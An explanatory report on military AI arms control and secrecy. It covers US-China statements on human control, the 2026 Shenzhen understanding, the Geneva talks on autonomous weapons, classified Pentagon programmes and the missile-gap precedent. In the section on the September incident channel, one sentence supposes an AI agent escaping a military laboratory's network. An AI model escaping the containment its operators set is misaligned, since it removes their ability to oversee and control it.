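# Arms races, secrecy and disputed compliance in military AI

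## What have governments agreed about military AI, and what would break it?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and the intelligence services that work with them. It includes decision-support software, which summarises a battle for a commander and suggests what to do next, and target-selection software, which lists objects or people to strike. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In cyber operations, AI systems search an opponent's networks for flaws and exploit them. In nuclear command, which runs from early-warning sensors to a leader's order to launch, AI may help officers judge whether an attack is under way.

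Since 2023 governments have accepted a few limits on military AI. Most of these limits require human involvement, meaning that a person must take part in a military decision, but governments have never agreed how large that part must be. The United States and China matter most because they are the two leading AI powers and have made three of the arrangements with each other. They made the latest two in a year when the United States was also expanding its military AI programmes.

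### Treaties, political statements and confidence-building measures

An agreed restriction is a limit that two or more states have accepted, by treaty or by political statement. A violation is conduct that breaks one. Much of what governments complain about in one another's armed forces is therefore not a violation. A rival's fast-growing drone fleet may be alarming, but the rival has committed no violation if it never accepted a limit on drones.

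A treaty binds its parties under international law, usually after each has ratified it, and it can provide for inspections. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, provided for them. It expired on 5 February 2026 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

In a political statement, governments publicly declare what they will or will not do, but no court can enforce these commitments. A state that breaks one damages its reputation and may provoke its rivals to respond. Such a statement can still contain an agreed restriction that a state can violate.

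A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. If one government leaves the hotline unanswered, the other has grounds to complain, but it can't accuse the first of exceeding a weapons limit, because the measure doesn't set one.

### The arrangements from 2023 to September 2026

The US State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and issued a revised version with its first endorsing states that November. The declaration was open to any state willing to endorse it. More than fifty had done so by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states accept that they should review the legality of their AI weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses,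 train operators, test systems, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Every commitment is worded as a "should", and several use words such as "appropriate", which leave each state to judge its own conduct.

The February draft also had a line on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which the drafters dropped from the November version. A year later, on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit on military AI, because it specifies a single decision and who must make it. It is also narrow. If an AI system misread radar data and falsely warned a president of incoming missiles, and the president then ordered a launch, the decision would still have been under human control in the sense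 of the Lima statement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, a commentary in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, sees new and possibly destabilising risks in this spread of AI through the decision-making of two nuclear powers.

The next step came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. After the summit, each government published a sentence or two on the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and an agreement to set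 up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, describes the same dialogue and channel but uses "AI" in place of "SI".

President Donald Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials continued to write "AI" in the document that confirmed the deal. The name has no military significance, but within two days of the summit the two governments' documents already differed on something the White House had described as agreed.

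The September texts do not limit any weapon. The published sentences also do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a state should report, for example, a drone that attacked the wrong ship or an AI agent that escaped from a military laboratory's network. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures and points out that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, in a one-page statement that ABC News described as light on details in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

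Xi did make one broader remark on that visit. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, he said that "AI must be kept under human control". The remark covers all AI, from chatbots to missiles, and is the baseline for judging what, if anything, the next summit added.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Neither government has published a joint text on military AI from that meeting. What the world knows of the understanding comes almost entirely from Bessent, who described it on the American business channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, records what he said, and he put it in three different ways:

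- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The rule about "any military decisions" has the widest reach but requires little, since a person must have some part in every decision, however minor, but the machine may still "make" it. The rule against autonomy covers only major actions but seems to require more for them, since a system could act autonomously even with a person nearby. The last rule is the weakest because it applies only to the moment of launch. A government could follow it throughout a war while repeatedly breaking the first rule.

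The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is far shorter on the subject. Its only sentence on AI reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, autonomy or major operations. It also presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own remark, although it uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" when describing an action plan for the relationship.

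One explanation is that Xi accepted a military rule at the meeting and Chinese officials preferred not to publicise it. Another is that Xi repeated his September statement about human control and the American side took it as a military commitment. Bessent's account supports the first explanation, since he had just come back from the meeting, had handled the AI talks with He Lifeng, and named the agreement among the major achievements of the trip. Chinese readouts also tend to give little detail, and the September one gave little. Still, the Chinese text fits the second explanation better, because it adds almost nothing to what Xi said in Washington.

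Trump's remarks are compatible with either explanation. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he says that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the day of the meeting, suggests that the two presidents disagreed on wider rules. The joint declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen does not settle the question either. Reuters' account of the declaration covers nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials, but not AI, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

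Whether Shenzhen produced an agreed restriction at all depends on how far one trusts the US Treasury Secretary's account of what China accepted. If Washington accused Beijing of a violation, Chinese diplomats could reply that they had never endorsed the rule. American officials could not easily say the same, since their own Treasury Secretary announced it on television. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

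### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The one forum where many states might write a treaty on the subject, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, met in Geneva that same week. The convention dates from 1980, has 128 parties, and restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

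A clear majority of states came to the convention's Seventh Review Conference wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the group. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, but the size of the majority depends slightly on the source. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters in its title, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

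The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. The Russian delegation raised procedural objections and argued that existing international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already governs autonomous technology. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last night of negotiations. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and then just an instrument. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegates reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

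The conference adopted that version on Saturday 21 November 2026. A group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Løvold is harsher, arguing that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any later move to binding rules and that states wanting such rules will have to look elsewhere. He seems right about the veto, since the adopted text requires the experts to work by consensus too.

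On Friday Bessent, a member of the American cabinet, praised an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions. By Saturday morning, American diplomats had helped to keep a binding version of that idea out of a treaty mandate. A government can consistently prefer a voluntary norm to a legal one, but that preference leaves the rule only in Bessent's spoken words, which are hard to apply.

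### Three systems, three loose words

A person can be "involved" in a decision by writing the software's rules, switching it on, watching it while ready to switch it off, or approving each shot, and Bessent did not say which is enough. "Major" in "major military actions" could refer to the number of weapons, the importance of the target, the death toll or the risk of a wider war.

Published definitions of "autonomous" conflict. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, Chinese diplomats defined lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Among other criteria, the weapon had to work without human intervention through the entire task and be impossible to stop once it had started. Many weapons meet the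 American definition but not the Chinese one.

The crew of an air-defence battery sets the sector to defend and the features that mark a threat, such as speed, height and heading, and then turns on the automatic mode. The battery then detects, classifies and fires by itself, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. The crew watches and can order it to hold fire.

The government that owns the battery would call this compliant. Its soldiers chose the place, the criteria and the mode, they can intervene throughout, and shooting down an incoming missile is small-scale self-defence. The Pentagon's directive requires senior-level review for other autonomous weapons but exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. A rival could answer that "any military decisions" seems to require a person to take part in the decision to fire this missile at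 this object, and nobody did. The rival's case becomes much stronger if the object turns out to be a crewed patrol aircraft over a disputed strait. The routine interception would then be a major military action, and nobody would have known that until the aircraft came down.

An officer orders a swarm of two hundred drones into an area to destroy air-defence radars. The drones divide the area among themselves, pick out targets and attack, perhaps for an hour and perhaps with their radio links jammed.

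Sending two hundred drones against an air-defence network clearly complies with Bessent's version about launching, because a human being launched the operation. The owner could also argue that the swarm is not a lethal autonomous weapon under the Chinese criteria of 2018, since a person began the task and could recall the drones. Under the Pentagon's definition, the swarm is autonomous from the moment it leaves, and Bessent's second rule forbids the attack if it counts as a major action. Jamming may also prevent the owner from recalling the drones in battle, so a swarm that satisfies a definition in quiet conditions could stop satisfying it during the fighting.

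Whether an attack counts as a major military action also depends on its size. Most people would hesitate to use that term for five drones attacking one radar. The threshold lies somewhere between five drones and two hundred, and no government has proposed a number.

Some software proposes targets for an officer to approve within seconds. It combines images, intercepted signals and location data, and shows one target after another on the officer's screen. The officer presses a key to approve or reject each one, and no weapon fires without the officer's approval.

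On paper, this arrangement gives people the largest role of the three. A person approves every strike, and the system is not autonomous under either the American or the Chinese definition, because it never attacks anything by itself. A government could present its logs as proof that it complies with all three of Bessent's versions. Yet an officer who spends ten seconds on each target can approve 360 in an hour, with no time to check where any of them came from. A critic would say that the software is making the decisions and the officer is only signing off on them. That critic has a stronger case if the standard is "human control", a phrase Xi used and Bessent did not, or the Red Cross's "meaningful human control", and a weaker one if a person only has to be "involved". Even if each of the 360 strikes is minor, together they may amount to an offensive that nobody considered as a whole.

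Wording that covers one of these systems tends to miss another. A rule about launching would cover none of them. A rule against autonomy would cover the swarm and probably the battery, but not the targeting software, which may affect the most lives. A rule that a person must take part in every decision would put both the United States and China in breach, since both countries' warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Neither government can want to be held to that reading, but each has reason to apply it to the other, and without an agreed text, a third party could not say that either was wrong. This assumes that everyone knows how the system worked, but outsiders may not be able to observe a person's part in a decision.

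### Verification and enforcement

None of the arrangements described here provides for verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreed restriction) or enforcement (consequences for a state that does not). The table lists the kind of conduct that would break each arrangement on almost any reading.

| Arrangement | Form | Conduct that would clearly break it | Verification or enforcement |
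|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political statement | An endorsing state fields a high-consequence AI weapon with no testing and no senior oversight | None; each state judges itself |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear use, November 2024 | Political statement | A machine launches a nuclear weapon and no person has decided to | None |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure | Nothing; there is no limit to exceed | None |
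| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Spoken understanding, described in detail only by the American side | A major operation begins and no person has taken any part | None; no agreed text |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Mandate to draft | Nothing yet | None |

The clear cases in the third column are extreme, and a government would have little reason to do most of them. Armies are likely to use automatic defences, swarms and rapid approval of targets, and it is disputed whether these uses would break the agreements.

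Existing humanitarian law binds the states concerned whether or not they use AI. An army that deliberately bombs civilians commits a war crime whether a person or an AI chose the target. The law governs whom an attack may hit and what precautions the attacker must take, but it does not expressly require a person to take part in the decision. A strike could therefore be lawful and still break the Shenzhen understanding, or comply with the understanding and be unlawful.

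Bessent said the September proposal was meant to move relations between the two leading AI powers "from opaque to more transparency." The incident channel is the closest any of these arrangements comes to a duty to report, but it works only if the state whose system caused the incident chooses to use it.

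## How do governments justify expanding secret military AI work?

Governments can rarely check what a rival is doing with military AI, but officials still make claims about it, and those claims influence how much each side builds. The process that leads from a claim to a secret programme usually has five steps. An official says something alarming about a rival, then infers that restraint would be unsafe. A ministry asks for money or an exemption from a rule. The government classifies much of the resulting work. The rival's officials then see whatever is still visible and may start the same process at home.

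An episode from early 2026 followed nearly all of these steps. News reports described talks between leading AI companies and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department reportedly wanted AI tools to search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws it could exploit in a conflict. An unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's position called this "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". When a Chinese reporter read that sentence out at a press briefing, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that American hackers had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before AI, and that China would protect itself "with all measures necessary". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published her answer in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

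The unnamed American did not say which guardrails were missing or name anyone who had promised them, and Mao did not specify the attacks or the measures. An official in either capital could have quoted the other side's remark to argue for a larger cyber budget.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, from "they have it" to "we must have it," which officials seldom defend. Suppose Chinese engineers field a drone swarm that can overwhelm a destroyer's guns. The US Navy could buy better guns, keep its destroyers farther from the coast, or build a secret swarm of its own. Knowing that the Chinese swarm exists is not enough to decide which of these is best, or whether a mutual limit would be cheaper than any of them. Someone who concludes from the swarm alone that the US must have one too has skipped this comparison. Classification then makes the comparison hard for outsiders, because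 both the intelligence about the swarm and the details of the response are secret.

### Cheating, stealing and winning

In public debate, people tend to treat three different complaints about a rival as one: that it broke a restriction it had agreed to, that it broke rules it never accepted, or that it is simply ahead.

Only the first is an accusation of a violation, and it is the most serious of the three because it affects whether any further agreement with that rival is worth signing. As far as the public record shows, no government had found a rival in breach of an agreed restriction on military AI by 5 December 2026. An American finding would normally appear in the State Department's annual compliance report. The 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. Department of State, 2025), goes through the nuclear agreements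 one by one, starting with New START. Officials draft these reports using evidence from the intelligence agencies (U.S. Department of State, 2024), so a secret finding on AI could exist.

A more mundane explanation for the silence is that rivals have had very few agreements to violate. Before the Shenzhen understanding, the United States and China shared only the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia share no limit on military AI.

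Complaints about rules that a rival never accepted are far more common. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. A smuggler who evades them breaks American law, but the Chinese government never promised to uphold that law. The same is largely true of distillation, in which engineers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. American AI companies forbid it in their terms of use, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, complained in a memo that foreign companies were copying American models this way. When reporters asked about the charge in September 2026, Mao credited China's progress to its own research and to open cooperation, according to *中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作 共促AI向善发展* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal china.com.

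The copying of American AI models is not evidence that Beijing would break a promise about military AI, because Beijing made no promise about copying. Copying could still well matter to an army, since a model trained cheaply on American models' answers might end up in a Chinese command post, and Washington may have good reason to tighten security at its laboratories. Smuggled chips in Russian weapons are a similar case. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian effort to narrow the gap with the West through smuggled hardware, which evades sanctions but does not violate any limit on AI.

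The claim that a rival is ahead involves no rule, and it is hard to assess because people can measure a lead in many ways. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development* relays a New York Times report that the Pentagon judged Chinese and Russian work on drones and autonomous systems to have overtaken its own. The analysts had studied a military parade held in China in September 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that American forces must build on their lead in adopting AI. Both assessments could be true, since a country may lead in software and lag in drones, but officials concluded from each that the US should go faster. If a ministry would ask for the same money whether it was ahead or behind, its position can't be the reason for the request.

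### The American documents of 2026

Hegseth's remark about a lead comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued as a six-page memo on 9 January. He orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race throughout. He uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph on software design, to explain why engineers must be able to swap components quickly. He names no rival and cites no broken agreement. When he announced the strategy, he said more bluntly that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", the Lokmat Times reported.

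The memo sets up seven projects. One, Swarm Forge, brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth also wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within thirty days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not written into law, and he lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. The memo also tells officials to accelerate further "special initiatives" in classified annexes, but gives no details about them.

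Hegseth openly argues that rivalry justifies haste, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It isn't clear whether "alignment" means AI systems doing what their operators intend or offices agreeing with one another, and he doesn't estimate either risk. Some analysts find the premise sound. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) treats the strategy as a serious attempt to reorganise the department around the idea that whoever learns and fields fastest will win. If that is right, the US would have reason to hurry even without Chinese misconduct. But the idea is an assumption about future wars, and the memo gives no evidence for it.

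President Donald Trump's directive of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to an accusation. Its opening section says that America's competitors have been using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The text names no competitor, gives no example and refers to no agreement, so it appears to hold competitors to an American standard rather than to a promise they made. Trump also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. That order does not prove that the agencies knew little, but the public has only the memorandum's assertion about how competitors use military AI.

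Trump gave the Pentagon ninety days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and promised a classified annex by the same deadline. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration as more careful than it was when it took office in 2025. The civil liberties group EPIC disagrees in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and calls the references to constitutional rights lip service. The memorandum contains support for both views, since it requires AI systems to be controllable and tested but also orders agencies to adopt them without delay. Which view proves right depends on guidance that officials may never publish.

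The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small Pentagon office that tests and buys drones, received $225.9 million for 2026. The administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) judged this the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. In DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026), a Pentagon budget official described the group as a "pathfinder" and expected the armed services to carry out many of its programmes, so the ratio probably exaggerates the change.

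Congress may not provide the money. The administration put $53.6 billion of the request into a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If the bill fails, DAWG is left with about $1 billion. Its director, Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, told a conference in September that the prospect "truly concerns me". According to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026), he was concerned because he had watched the wars in Ukraine and Iran and seen that an enemy can use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship. When asked about the programmes at stake, he declined to describe them, saying "all of our systems are all classified".

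On 30 September, in the month of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the Pentagon's first new command of that rank since Space Command in 2019. He argued that war was changing faster than the bureaucracy behind it, and that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, low-cost weapons. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, contains no accusation against China or anyone else. The command is due to start work in late 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). Its start-up money also depends on the doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), published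 in late October.

### What Chinese and Russian officials cite

Chinese officials often refer to American programmes. On 11 March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that American forces had used AI in Venezuela and Iran. He warned against giving algorithms the power of life and death, mentioned *The Terminator*, and opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", as quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He did not accuse the United States of breaking an agreement.

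Six weeks later, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, treated the same American campaign as a model. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the newspaper saw the Iran war as the first in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from intelligence through target identification and planning to assessment. It said rapid adoption by the Chinese forces was "inevitable". It wanted early-warning systems that predict an enemy's intent, software that generates several battle plans at once, and swarms that manoeuvre and attack on their own, but it also asked for a human in the loop.

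Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, had already called Beijing's criticism hypocritical. That description is fair but incomplete. They also found Chinese military writers worrying about over-reliance on machines in articles meant for officers rather than foreign audiences, so the concern about human control does not look like pure propaganda. A newspaper commentary shows how Chinese officers are encouraged to interpret American conduct, but it is weaker evidence than a budget, and no published Chinese document links a specific sum to a specific American programme.

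The Chinese foreign ministry rejects the idea of a race. On the day Trump signed his memorandum, Mao said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", as reported in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun responded to American AI companies that had called China's progress a threat. He said that spreading such stories serves nobody, according to the headline of *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026). A commentary on the policy site China-US Focus acknowledges that China says it does not want an arms race, but adds that both countries are investing faster because they fear falling behind.

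Russian officials usually justify military AI by the needs of the war in Ukraine. In December 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told his ministry's board that AI would make operations more effective and commanders' decisions more efficient. He added that deliveries of drones that acquire targets automatically had begun that year (TASS, *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*, 2025). In a 2024 speech reported by The Moscow Times, he spoke of gaining "a full advantage over the enemy" through AI, drones and new tactics, and blamed the invasion on the desire of the United States and its allies for dominance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy*, an outside analysis, makes the more direct claim that Ukraine's success with the help of American AI companies pushed Russia to speed up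 its military AI work.

Under its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, Russia plans to use AI in its strategic nuclear forces as well as in air defence and command systems. That may be the most worrying item in any of these plans, but it breaks no restriction Russia has agreed to, because Russia never joined the Lima statement.

### What is secret, and who can still look

Governments keep military AI work secret to different degrees. A government may publish the total cost of a programme but hide what the money buys, as the Pentagon does with Marks's group. It may also keep contracts secret, including the supplier's name. Test results are usually secret, because a list of a weapon's failures would help an enemy defeat it. The most secret American work is in special access programmes, which limit who may know of them more strictly than ordinary classified programmes do. The Pentagon will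 not admit that some of these exist.

Congress learns more about secret programmes than the public does. American law requires the defence secretary to report each year on special access programmes to the committees that oversee and fund the armed forces. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can waive most of that report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those few legislators generally cannot bring in outside experts or explain to colleagues why they object, so they exercise their power through the budget. The fight over the reconciliation bill may restrain the drone programme more than any doubt about China would, though it has nothing to do with such doubt.

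Auditors can examine fewer programmes in more depth. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has staff with security clearances and has examined the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The Pentagon also has an inspector general, but the defence secretary may halt an investigation on national security grounds if Congress is told why. Under Trump's June memorandum, one check stays inside the executive branch. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. They report these exceptions to two presidential assistants, and the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

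Judges tend to defer to government claims of secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government said the report would expose secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the Air Force declassified it decades later, it described poor maintenance and crew errors and revealed little about the equipment. American courts still apply the state secrets privilege that the case established.

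Reporters can file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified records, and an agency may refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The public has often learned more from leaks. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had combined secret intercepts with public sources and used AI to write up the result, and the intelligence report identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review, completed before the boarding, found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the material. These details come from Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times* that draws on CNN. The public learned of the incident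 months later, and only through leaks.

Chinese and Russian citizens have far fewer ways to find out about secret military AI work. China's legislature approves a defence total with little detail, and no Chinese court or newspaper could force the army to open a weapons programme to scrutiny. The Communist Party does investigate its own arms makers. Tan Ruisong, the former chairman of the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC, received a suspended death sentence in March 2026 for bribery, embezzlement and other crimes, which Morris and colleagues connect to contracting and restructuring in the defence sector. Foreign researchers work from the army's published purchasing records. A study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used 2,857 Chinese contract notices related to military AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cautions that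 outsiders have limited visibility into Russia's wartime economy.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The best-known example of how long a false claim can survive when the evidence is secret comes from nuclear missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built as an intercontinental missile. Many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon outnumber their own. The intelligence agencies' secret estimates at first supported this conclusion, then fell as better evidence came in.

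| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 in the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in September 1961 | About 4 |

The United States had several dozen such missiles by then. There was a gap, and it was in America's favour.

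President Dwight Eisenhower suspected that the missile gap did not exist. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no fields of deployed missiles. But the planes had covered only part of the country, so the photographs could not prove that there were no missiles elsewhere. Eisenhower also could not show them to the public without admitting that he was sending aircraft into Soviet airspace. Senator Stuart Symington and the columnist Joseph Alsop kept warning of the gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

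Satellite photographs showed that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and over the following year analysts searched the places where Soviet missiles might have been. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the White House promptly distanced itself from the remark. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, did not publicly describe American forces as clearly superior until that October.

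Secrecy had made the error hard to correct, because critics could not see the photographs that undercut their case and officials who knew about the photographs could not cite them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and the Navy gave much lower ones. Air Force analysts filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions that suited their service, though that does not make them dishonest.

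The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s after the estimate was corrected. Kennedy had other motives, and the Air Force had asked for more missiles, so the bad estimate does not explain the whole build-up. But by the time the programme's original justification collapsed, it had acquired budgets, factories and supporters. The evidence that corrected the estimate was also secret, so secrecy does not only protect mistakes. Analysts could make that correction because missile launchers were large, fixed objects that could be counted from orbit. An alleged lead in targeting software cannot be checked in this way because there is nothing comparable to count.

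### A real threat, or a useful one

The case for both urgency and secrecy is serious. Cheap drones have changed the war in Ukraine, Russia is taking delivery of drones that find their own targets, and Chinese military writers want swarms. At the prices Marks compares, an attacker who used a thousand $100,000 drones to destroy one $2 billion ship would spend a twentieth of what the defender lost. This assumes that the attack succeeds, but a navy would be reckless to wait for proof. Secrecy matters because an opponent who knew how a swarm divides up its targets could design decoys to fool it. Publishing the evidence about a rival's swarm might also get a spy killed.

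Critics of race language argue that it shifts attention from what a weapon does to how fast a country can get it, and that some people benefit from the shift. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), where they distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the rhetoric, which can do damage even where no race exists. On this view, talk of a race can help cause one, because officials who believe they are racing have a reason to cut corners on safety and to treat cooperation with the rival as a loss.

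*Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, 2022) describes two races based on mistaken fears. American scientists built the atomic bomb in fear of a German bomb that was nowhere near completion, and Americans repeated the mistake in peacetime when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Current proposals are uncomfortably similar. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The introduction to *PLA Daily Translation*, an English version of a Chinese military article about such AI, cites the recommendation as a sign of how often Americans invoke China as a reason to race. These two mistakes don't show that every race is imaginary,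 since the Soviet Union did build a large missile force later in the 1960s.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to the term "arms race". Scholars define an arms race as rivals' military spending growing unusually fast in response to each other, and AI then took less than one per cent of the American defence budget. That argument is weaker now, because the $54.6 billion request alone comes to about 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the administration wants for defence in 2027, although the money has only been requested. Scharre also feared that armed forces would rush out systems before testing them properly, each worried that the other would get there first. Hegseth's order to approach risks "as if we were at war" supports that fear more strongly than anything Scharre could quote in 2021.

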